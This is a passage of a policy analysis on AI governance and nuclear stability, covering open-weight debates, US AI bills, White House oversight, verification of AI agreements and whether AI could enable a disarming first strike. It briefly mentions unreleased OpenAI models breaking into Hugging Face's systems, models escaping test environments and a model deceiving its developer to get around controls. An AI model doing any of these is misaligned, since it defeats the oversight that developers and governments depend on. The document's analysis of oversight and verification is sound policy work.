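Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, combined several of these arguments in the company's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He told Axios that he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). He proposes giving everyone superintelligence so that people and institutions hold one another in check.

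He illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He expects the same in computer security, where a single owner of superintelligence could break into almost any computer system, but universal access would let everyone repair their systems.

Equally good lawyers produce fair results partly because a judge runs the trial and the state enforces the verdict, but nuclear powers have no such authority above them. Schelling also showed, in his work on surprise attack, that two equally armed states can be very unstable if striking first gives a large advantage. Equal access to AI would therefore stabilise a nuclear rivalry only if AI did not make striking first more attractive, a condition Zuckerberg does not discuss.

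He concedes that a self-improving AI running on a fraction of the world's computing power might become more powerful than everyone else combined. To prevent this, he wants Meta, other frontier developers and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive, while devoting most of it to ordinary people's goals. This fits poorly with the rest of the essay, because a handful of companies would maintain the balance of power on behalf of the billions of people using the AI.

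The essay supports open release only in part. In its July 2025 statement *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta said it would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg calls open source a positive force, opposes restrictions on foreign open models, and promises that Meta will resume releasing "some" of its own. On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a light model that can run on a personal computer, under a permissive licence, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. It did not commit to publishing its best models, and most people would get their superintelligence from Meta as a free or paid service.

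Zuckerberg accepts more government involvement than his language about freedom suggests. He supports export controls on chips, and he wants frontier developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets access. But he objects to reviews that delay release, and says even a month's delay could put American leadership at risk. The state would therefore see the most powerful models first but have little power to stop their release, which is roughly the reverse of what a supporter of strategic stability would want.

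Critics of the essay included Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to bring about a pause. In Aguirre's view, distributing superintelligence widely doesn't help if people can't control it.

### Favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the risk from superintelligence more seriously than Zuckerberg does, and worries that it could bring disaster or leave humanity permanently powerless. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) sets out a philosophy he calls "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technology in general, but especially technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software.

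If defence is easy and widespread, a society needs fewer controls on who may have dangerous tools. Buterin therefore questions how much of the danger needs a state to manage it. His position is more cautious than support for open release for its own sake, because a supporter of d/acc has a reason to withhold a model that mainly helps attackers.

Nuclear history shows how hard it can be to tell defensive and offensive technology apart. A missile shield looks purely defensive, but it is most useful to a country that strikes first. A vaccine could likewise protect an attacker's own population from a pathogen the attacker plans to release. d/acc works best for technologies that protect everyone at once, such as clean indoor air or software without known flaws. It helps less with problems such as keeping submarines from being detected.

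Defence also takes time. People reduced smog and acid rain after living with them for years, but they might not get a second chance if a superintelligence escaped control. Buterin recognises that defence may not be ready in time, and he discusses making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, giving international bodies a way to cut the world's available computing power for a year or two. The second measure would be stronger than anything Kissinger and Allison proposed.

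### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether AI will upset the balance between states in the way the stability argument assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that a new capability has little effect until people turn it into products and organisations rearrange their work around it, which happens slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power over the world.

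They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, arguing that keeping AI in a few hands would require intrusive enforcement and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They would put defences where attacks arrive. A request to a model for a persuasive email may not reveal whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check who sent the message and where its links lead. They still want governments to collect reports of AI incidents, require transparency and protect whistleblowers.

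AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* applies similar reasoning to open models. It recommends permitting powerful ones by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. However, a regulator who waits for proof of harm may get it only after thousands of people have copied the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about how quickly institutions adopt AI, so rapid progress in what models can do doesn't refute it. Their claim fits Perry World House's observation that armed forces integrate new tools slowly. The hardest case for them is automated AI research, which could speed up inside one company even if hospitals and armies changed nothing. The Hugging Face incident is a small example of harm that came directly from a developer's tests, before anyone had adopted the models. Still, Hugging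 Face's staff investigated it by fairly ordinary means, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have hoped.

### Who profits

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Forlini notes that its largest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend on it less. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that Nvidia benefits when many developers train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Replit, which signed the letter, builds services on other companies' models and would like cheaper ones. OpenAI sells closed models but may fear federal control over releases more than it fears open competitors. Kostanyan's employer, Reflection, also signed the letter.

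Meta makes its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. PPC Land, a news site about advertising, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising". An agent that knows a user's health, family and finances could be very valuable to an advertising business. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta could not read, which would limit the company's access to this information if people used it.

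The open-weight movement opposes concentrated power, but it also relies heavily on one company. When Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, industry insiders feared that American support for open models would fade, Gladstein reports. Huang returned in less than two weeks, and Combs (2026), in *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia*, reports that the share price jumped by about 30%.

Anthropic has a financial stake in this debate, since it sells access to closed models and was preparing to offer shares to the public. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had long accused some companies of exaggerating the danger to win licensing rules because they would rather not compete with open source, in a remark quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Amodei denied that he was protecting his business, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight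 AI ban* (2026). His opposition to a ban supports his denial, since a ban on Chinese models would have removed cheap competitors. However, his campaign against distillation would help Anthropic as well as the United States.

Even his proposal to test open and closed models alike would affect their developers differently. If a closed model passes and later turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter, suspend accounts or withdraw it. The developer of an open model can't do any of this to copies already downloaded, so a cautious regulator would have reason to set a higher standard for open models.

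## What governments are asked to do, and what they have done

The mandatory tests Amodei calls for would give government a moderate amount of power. Other proposals range from requiring companies to publish their safety plans to state ownership of frontier AI. By early December 2026, Congress was considering several of these measures but had enacted none of the main ones, although the Trump administration had built something close to a licensing system without a statute.

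### From disclosure to state ownership

Disclosure rules, which give the state the least power, require a company to publish its safety plan, report accidents and tell the government what its newest models can do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such rules, even though the federal government has lately opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Disclosure reduces the risk of surprise. A government that receives these reports is less likely to learn about a breakthrough from a foreign spy agency's reaction to it, and published reports give rivals better information than rumour. But disclosure does not stop a company from developing anything, and some reports would alarm rivals. If a company reported that it was about to automate its research, Beijing would take it as a sign that time was running out.

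Testing before release lets outsiders check a developer's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar case for relying on verifiable evidence over faith in institutions. Tests mainly reduce the risk that terrorists or criminals will get a dangerous model, and they may catch a fault before an army or a power company depends on the model. They don't cover what a developer does with a model before releasing it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were unreleased, and the automated research that worries Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would also take place inside a company. A testing rule has to cover internal use to address either danger.

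A licensing requirement keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, whereas a model that officials can only object to goes on sale unless they act. An overworked agency therefore delays models under licensing but lets them through when it can only object. Licensing also eases the competition Brundage described, in which companies cut testing to keep up with each other, because no domestic company can get ahead by skipping the tests. It has no effect on foreign companies or on a government's own military projects.

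A power to halt development is the most direct protection against losing control of a system. It would also let a government threatened with sabotage by a rival stop the research and tell the rival that it had done so. The power is less useful if the rival continues its own research, and a government cannot use it to recall a model whose weights are already public.

State ownership would remove the profit motive and give officials control over every decision. The closest proposal is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's Manhattan Project, though the commission's aim was to win the race. Allison thinks nationalising the leading companies is a fantasy in the United States. State ownership could also make a preventive attack more likely, since a rival would probably see a secret government programme as a weapon.

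So these five measures rank differently by how much power they give the state than by how they affect stability. Disclosure that a rival can read may reassure it more than government ownership would. None of the five, when applied to companies, covers the use of AI in nuclear command, where the government is the customer.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main American proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none is law.

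| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | House bill | Senate bill | Discussion draft in the House |
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a model |
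| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | The regulator could set them |

FRONTIER has the longest history. Its first version came from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the full title as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that this version went to committee on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it. Obernolte has not joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

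The *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes how the July version would work. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety plans and the terms for licensing outside verifiers. Companies would have to report four kinds of incident: theft of a model's weights or unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, says the licensed verifiers would continually assess the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend development or deployment in an emergency.

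The reports of stolen weights would be especially useful for strategy, because the United States can't judge how far ahead it is without knowing whether China already has a copy of the best American model. Otherwise, FRONTIER relies on each company to write its own plan and on verifiers to check whether the plan is adequate. This is flexible, but a state that wants to reassure a rival would have no common standard to cite.

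Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company. MONITOR goes further by requiring approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.

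Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE to be the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before they released them, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. Most unusually, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, could hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into development. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

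This is close to the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja want rival states to enforce by sabotage. A law against fully automated research would let the United States stop its own companies from crossing that line, and China would have less reason to attack them if it could tell whether Washington was enforcing the law. The published summaries describe no way for a foreign government to check.

SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Jacobs's office, says SAFE would impose civil penalties and describes the emergency power as "targeted". The Commerce Secretary would get that power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, some months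 after the date by which Brundage expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better than people.

Staffing is another difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's plan for CAISI to test models before release would have force only if the agency could keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing. That favours SAFE's method over the other two, if Congress pays for enough evaluators.

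### How the debate in Congress shifted

The proposals became stronger over six months. In early June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden some state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law. FRONTIER's July version would also have overridden state rules on auditing and incident reports. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

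Members of the House responded to the Hugging Face incident within days by proposing a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, though it would still override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation and executive action in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

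Few of these proposals rest mainly on the nuclear balance. The sponsors of SAFE cite public safety, critical infrastructure, national security and models that break out of test environments. Concerns about loss of control and cyberattacks have moved Congress further than concerns about strategic stability. The resulting powers could still help with stability, but nobody has designed them for that purpose, which may be why they do so little to inform other governments.

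### The White House

The Trump administration's position has been harder to determine. Bullock says officials spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks and concentrated on overriding state safety laws. Their tone changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Around the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. But that same week, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

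The administration has been stricter in practice than this suggests. In June, officials in effect made Anthropic withdraw two models. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was describing a de facto licensing regime under a framework that the administration had not published. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

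A secret framework is a poor way to reassure a nuclear rival such as China, which can't read the limits and might reasonably suspect that the framework is meant to give the American armed forces first use of the best models. Secrecy may work well enough against terrorists, who don't need to know the rules, but it also leaves companies with little basis for challenging a decision.

The public part of the policy is voluntary. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor,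 and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

These deadlines are close, while most of SAFE has no deadline that near. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Each company also chooses its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards. The accord gives the government a list of promises to hold companies to, and the accord's unpublished framework may give the government the means to enforce them.

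### Self-regulation and voluntary pauses

A 2026 working paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, proposes that the AI industry regulate itself with government backing. American finance already has a similar arrangement. A private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes rules for stockbrokers, examines brokers and can expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the private body's rules and can overrule it.

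An industry body for AI could hire the people who understand the newest models, who mostly work for the companies, and could change its rules in weeks. State backing would deal with any company that refuses to join. The model works best where members share an interest in one another's good behaviour. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American plant operators set up a body to inspect each other, because another accident anywhere could have shut down all their plants. AI companies have a similar reason to prevent a public disaster. They have less reason to slow down research that frightens China, so the state would have to set limits on that research.

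Anthropic has tried restraint on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its work on keeping models under control. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

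The last measure is the most interesting for stability, because it puts a six-week delay into the cycle in which AI helps to build better AI. The effect is probably tiny, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It does show that a company can hold back without going out of business, and a government could copy it. But it gives China no assurance, because Anthropic can end it at any time.

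In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and says it would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was asking for less legal control over AI than its own voluntary measures suggest is necessary.

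### Talks between governments, and the 2023 programme

Kissinger and Allison wanted Biden and Xi to discuss AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The two presidents did so and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI risks. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, China and more than twenty other countries had also signed a declaration on AI safety at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023. CSIS observes that later international meetings turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

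The subject has stayed on the leaders' agenda under Trump. He said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi favoured guardrails, but his remark does not commit either government to limits, tests or inspections.

Much of the 2023 programme therefore exists in a weaker form. Kissinger and Allison asked for a commission of nonpartisan former leaders to recommend mandatory safeguards. The closest equivalent is the Super Intelligence Force, a group of serving officials under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, which negotiates with companies directly. It can act faster than a commission, but it is not independent of the president. Kissinger and Allison also asked for mandatory stress tests before release. Companies now face an unpublished government framework and have promised to hire auditors, but the bills that would make tests compulsory are still pending in Congress. Schmidt's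 2021 complaint that the country was moving too slowly still applies to its laws.

The gap between what governments are asked to do and what they have done is largest in international cooperation. The 2023 article's proposals ended with an agency comparable to the IAEA, but no such agency exists for AI. Kissinger and Allison were right that a government can act at home without waiting for a rival. They expected domestic action to lead to negotiation, but so far domestic measures have developed largely without it.

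### How an inspector could check an AI agreement

Negotiation is difficult partly because governments would need a way to check each other's compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, describes ten methods in three groups. Five need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need its permission: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two depend on the chips themselves, which could report their location or what they are doing.

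Most of these methods focus on hardware, because the computing available to a training run is roughly the number of chips times the speed of each chip times how long they run. If a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would need about 19 months.

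Inspectors in this example don't have to find every chip. If they account for all but 5,000, a cheat needs more than a year and a half to break the limit once, which gives spies and whistleblowers time to notice. But that time shrinks as methods improve. If researchers learn to get the same result with a tenth of the computing, the hidden site could produce it in only 58 days, and the treaty's members would have to lower the limit or count chips more strictly.

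Tracking chips is feasible in principle. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one thousandth of a second proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. A regulator with several such servers could tell whether a chip sold to Malaysia was still there. The method doesn't show what the chip is doing, and it works only on chips that carry the necessary cryptographic keys. Smugglers can also disconnect a chip, and the regulator would then know only that it was missing.

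An inspector has to get into the data centre to learn what the chips are doing. The inspector could compare the operator's records with the data centre's electricity use, or rerun a small part of a training run to see whether the result matches the records. The access needed to detect cheating may also be enough to steal a model, a problem that Delaney identified in MAIM.

Another weakness of a limit on the size of training runs is that a company can automate its research without breaking it, by running thousands of copies of a model it has already trained. An agreement aimed at automated research would therefore have to cover how developers use their models, which is harder to observe than how many chips they own. SAFE seems to be written to address this, since it lets CAISI limit the growth in capabilities as well as the inputs to development, but measuring that growth requires testing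 the models.

### Guarantees built into the chips

Hardware guarantees are meant to let a country prove what its chips are doing without letting foreigners look inside them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is based on a design in which a second processor monitors the AI chip's work and checks it against a set of rules. A tamper-resistant casing protects both. The paper considers two kinds of agreement. Under one, the device only produces evidence that the owner has kept the rules. Under the other, it enforces the rules, which the parties can update by sending instructions with the required digital signatures.

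The paper argues that this could support strategic stability. Suppose no advanced chip in the United States or China could be used for a training run above an agreed size unless both governments approved. Neither government could then secretly build a far more powerful system, so each could expect its nuclear deterrent to be about as safe next year as it is now. They would not need to trust each other's intentions or have spies inside each other's companies. The device would also reduce false alarms, which caused most of the mistaken attacks in the earlier illustration.

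The paper acknowledges large practical problems. Somebody has to decide which chips are powerful enough to need a device. Millions of chips without one are already in use, and the agreement has to account for them or wait until they are obsolete. Whoever controls the rules could abuse that control, for instance by disabling a rival's computers. The paper also models the agreement as a game and finds that it could be stable, but only under certain assumptions about what states want and how much they fear a catastrophe. A government that thought the danger was small would have more reason to break the agreement, as in the calculations about racing.

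Hardware guarantees are a more promising way to protect a deterrent against a sudden jump to superintelligence than against a specialised military tool. The device can measure how much computing a task uses, but it may not be able to tell what the task is for. A system that picks out submarines from sonar recordings might be fairly small, and its usefulness would come from the navy's sensors and data. It could stay below any limit that still allowed ordinary commercial AI.

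Getting both countries to trust the device itself may be the hardest part. American companies design most of the best AI chips, so a Chinese official would wonder whether the device had hidden features that served the US government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. Both countries would probably have to examine the design together, monitor the factories and take apart randomly chosen chips.

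### What an inspection agency would need

AI oversight has no agreed unit of measurement like the "significant quantity" that IAEA inspectors use. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country could make one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Computing power is the obvious candidate for an AI equivalent, but the amount needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

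An AI agency would also need a starting inventory of the world's advanced chips, which no public body has. It would need the right to visit sites that a government had not declared. The IAEA's inspectors mostly lacked that right until the 1990s, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme led to an agreement that widened their access, and countries can still decline to sign it. The agency would also need people who could assess a frontier model, and it would have to compete for them with the companies that pay them best.

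Governments could build some of this before they agree on any limits. They could fund tests of location checks and tamper-resistant casings, train inspectors at their own companies, and exchange lists of large data centres, as the superpowers once exchanged data about missiles. This would fit Baker's advice to prepare the methods in advance, and would show whether they work while a failure would do little harm.

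Governments would still have to decide what happens when an inspector finds a violation. The IAEA can report a country to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. They are also the two countries most likely to break an agreement on frontier AI, so an agency with the same procedure could expose a violation by either one but could not count on the Council to punish it.

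## Could AI remove a state's ability to retaliate?

An agreement on frontier AI would matter most if AI could let one nuclear power attack another without suffering retaliation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discussed how this might happen. An attacker could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could instead disable the systems that carry the order to retaliate, shoot down whatever the rival fired back, or combine these methods.

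### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks nearly all electromagnetic radiation, so radar is of little use underwater and navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Engineers are also making submarines quieter, and shipping is adding to the noise in the oceans. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other.

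AI might help find submarines by combining many weak signals. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface that satellite radar can detect in some conditions. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also discusses satellites that measure depth with pulses of light. These could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Satellites could track a submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow it. Most of these drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves.

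The defender can jam the sensors, sabotage them, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their submarines near home, where their own sensors help protect them. James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, reports a suggestion that submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. That would keep enemy ships away but give satellites a much smaller area to search.

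Soviet submarines were vulnerable from the 1960s to the 1980s. They were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the US Navy was good at tracking them. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* also describes a secret American study from 1983, which found that, under generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States did not attack. This is only one case, but it suggests that a leader needs much more than a promising study to risk a nuclear war.

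### How many submarines have to survive

Suppose a country has *n* submarines at sea, and an attacker has a probability *p* of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

1 − *pⁿ*.

The table gives the results for four submarines. The last column shows the case where the outcomes are fully correlated, because one breakthrough either exposes the whole fleet or fails completely. The probabilities are illustrative.

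| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that at least one survives, if outcomes are independent | Chance that at least one survives, if one breakthrough decides everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 50% |
| 90% | 34% | 10% |
| 99% | 4% | 1% |

Even an exceptionally capable navy that could destroy nine out of ten submarines would leave its government facing a 34% chance of retaliation. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. A leader would have to think that disarming the rival was worth about a one-in-three chance of losing many cities.

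The leader also would not know that the chance of retaliation was 34%. If *p* could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, that chance could be anywhere from 48% to 19%, and nobody could rehearse the attack to find out. Even a 4% chance of retaliation might deter an attack in peacetime, but it might not in a crisis, because a leader who believes the other side is about to fire will compare that risk with the near-certainty of being hit.

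Doubling the fleet to eight submarines raises the chance of survival from 34% to 57% when *p* is 90%, but only from 4% to 8% when *p* is 99%. Against very good sensors, better hiding helps more than extra submarines. Decoys that brought *p* down from 99% to 90% would raise the chance of survival from 4% to 34%.

Adding submarines doesn't help if one breakthrough exposes them all. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes how that might happen. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic traces of metal hulls, but they need to work at higher temperatures to be practical at sea. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that do, though the paper reports no confirmed breakthrough. Land-based missiles or bombers would give a country some protection against this, which Britain lacks because its nuclear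 weapons are carried only by submarines.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and in darkness, and AI can search those images. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) compares military tracking to the phone apps that American car insurers offer customers. The apps record speed, routes and left turns, which an insurer can use to work out whether a parent or a teenager is driving. An army could similarly combine images with data from hacked phones to learn how a missile unit behaves.

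An attacker also has to know where the launcher will be when the missile lands. During a ten-minute missile flight, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could get nearly 7 kilometres from its last known position. Its commander can defeat predictions based on habit by choosing routes at random. Fearon points out that AI cannot predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private, at least until the order goes out.

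Having many launchers also helps the defender. If an attacker had a 98% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one survived. But a single launcher carries far fewer warheads than a submarine, so a missile shield might stop its warheads.

The launchers are most exposed in peacetime, when, according to Pimpale, Russia and China keep them in garrisons. An attacker would not need AI to find them there. Sending them onto the roads would protect them, but in a crisis the other side might take it as preparation for an attack.

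### Stopping the missiles that survive

According to Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired one at each of 44 warheads, it would stop about 24. If a submarine launched 200 warheads, about 176 would get through. Firing four interceptors at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 96%, but the 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads.

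Pimpale argues that cost is the main obstacle to missile defense, and that AI could remove it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the shield. A country with a large lead in AI might automate most of its military engineering and cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The leading country could then afford a shield of perhaps 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

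The numbers don't quite support this argument. Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but an interceptor that falls from $10 million to $100,000 has become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even that would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending, so making both free would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest pays for materials, technicians and some engineering. Pimpale replies that the price of bought-in components also consists largely of research and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

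The rival could also change its weapons by adding decoys or building missiles that change course unpredictably. Fearon argues that a rival facing even a perfect missile shield would deliver bombs in other ways, such as by smuggling them into the country or releasing underwater vehicles near ports. Drug smugglers regularly get through borders, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields, so there is good reason to think a determined state could still retaliate. This is not very reassuring, because a bomb hidden in a foreign city would be hard to guard and could start a war if somebody found it.

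### Attacking command systems

An attacker might stop anyone from ordering the use of the weapons, rather than attack the weapons themselves. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, American nuclear command has more than 250 separate systems. Operators can air-gap the most important ones, which means keeping them off outside networks. For messages that have to travel by radio, Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper.

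Air gaps can fail, as they did when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no connection to the internet. But a cyberattack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side recovered.

A short delay in responding might be enough for an attacker to destroy missiles in silos, whose positions everyone knows. A state can avoid losing them by launching them as soon as its sensors detect an attack, a policy known as launch on warning. A missile from a nearby submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but AI might help an attacker confuse it or make leaders distrust it. Submarines at sea are much less vulnerable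 to delay because they don't have to fire within minutes.

A state can also arrange for retaliation to go ahead without its leaders. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a Soviet system that would pass authority to launch down the chain of command if an attack cut off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow automatically if an attack endangered its command system. These arrangements make retaliation more certain but increase the risk of a mistaken launch.

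### Whether the countermeasures would hold

Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to give any state high confidence in a disarming strike. He compares speculation about unlimited AI powers to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules. Even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics, predict random choices or use information it could not get. A disarming strike would have thousands of steps, many relying on hardware that might fail, and no one could test the whole plan. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be too hard for any computer.

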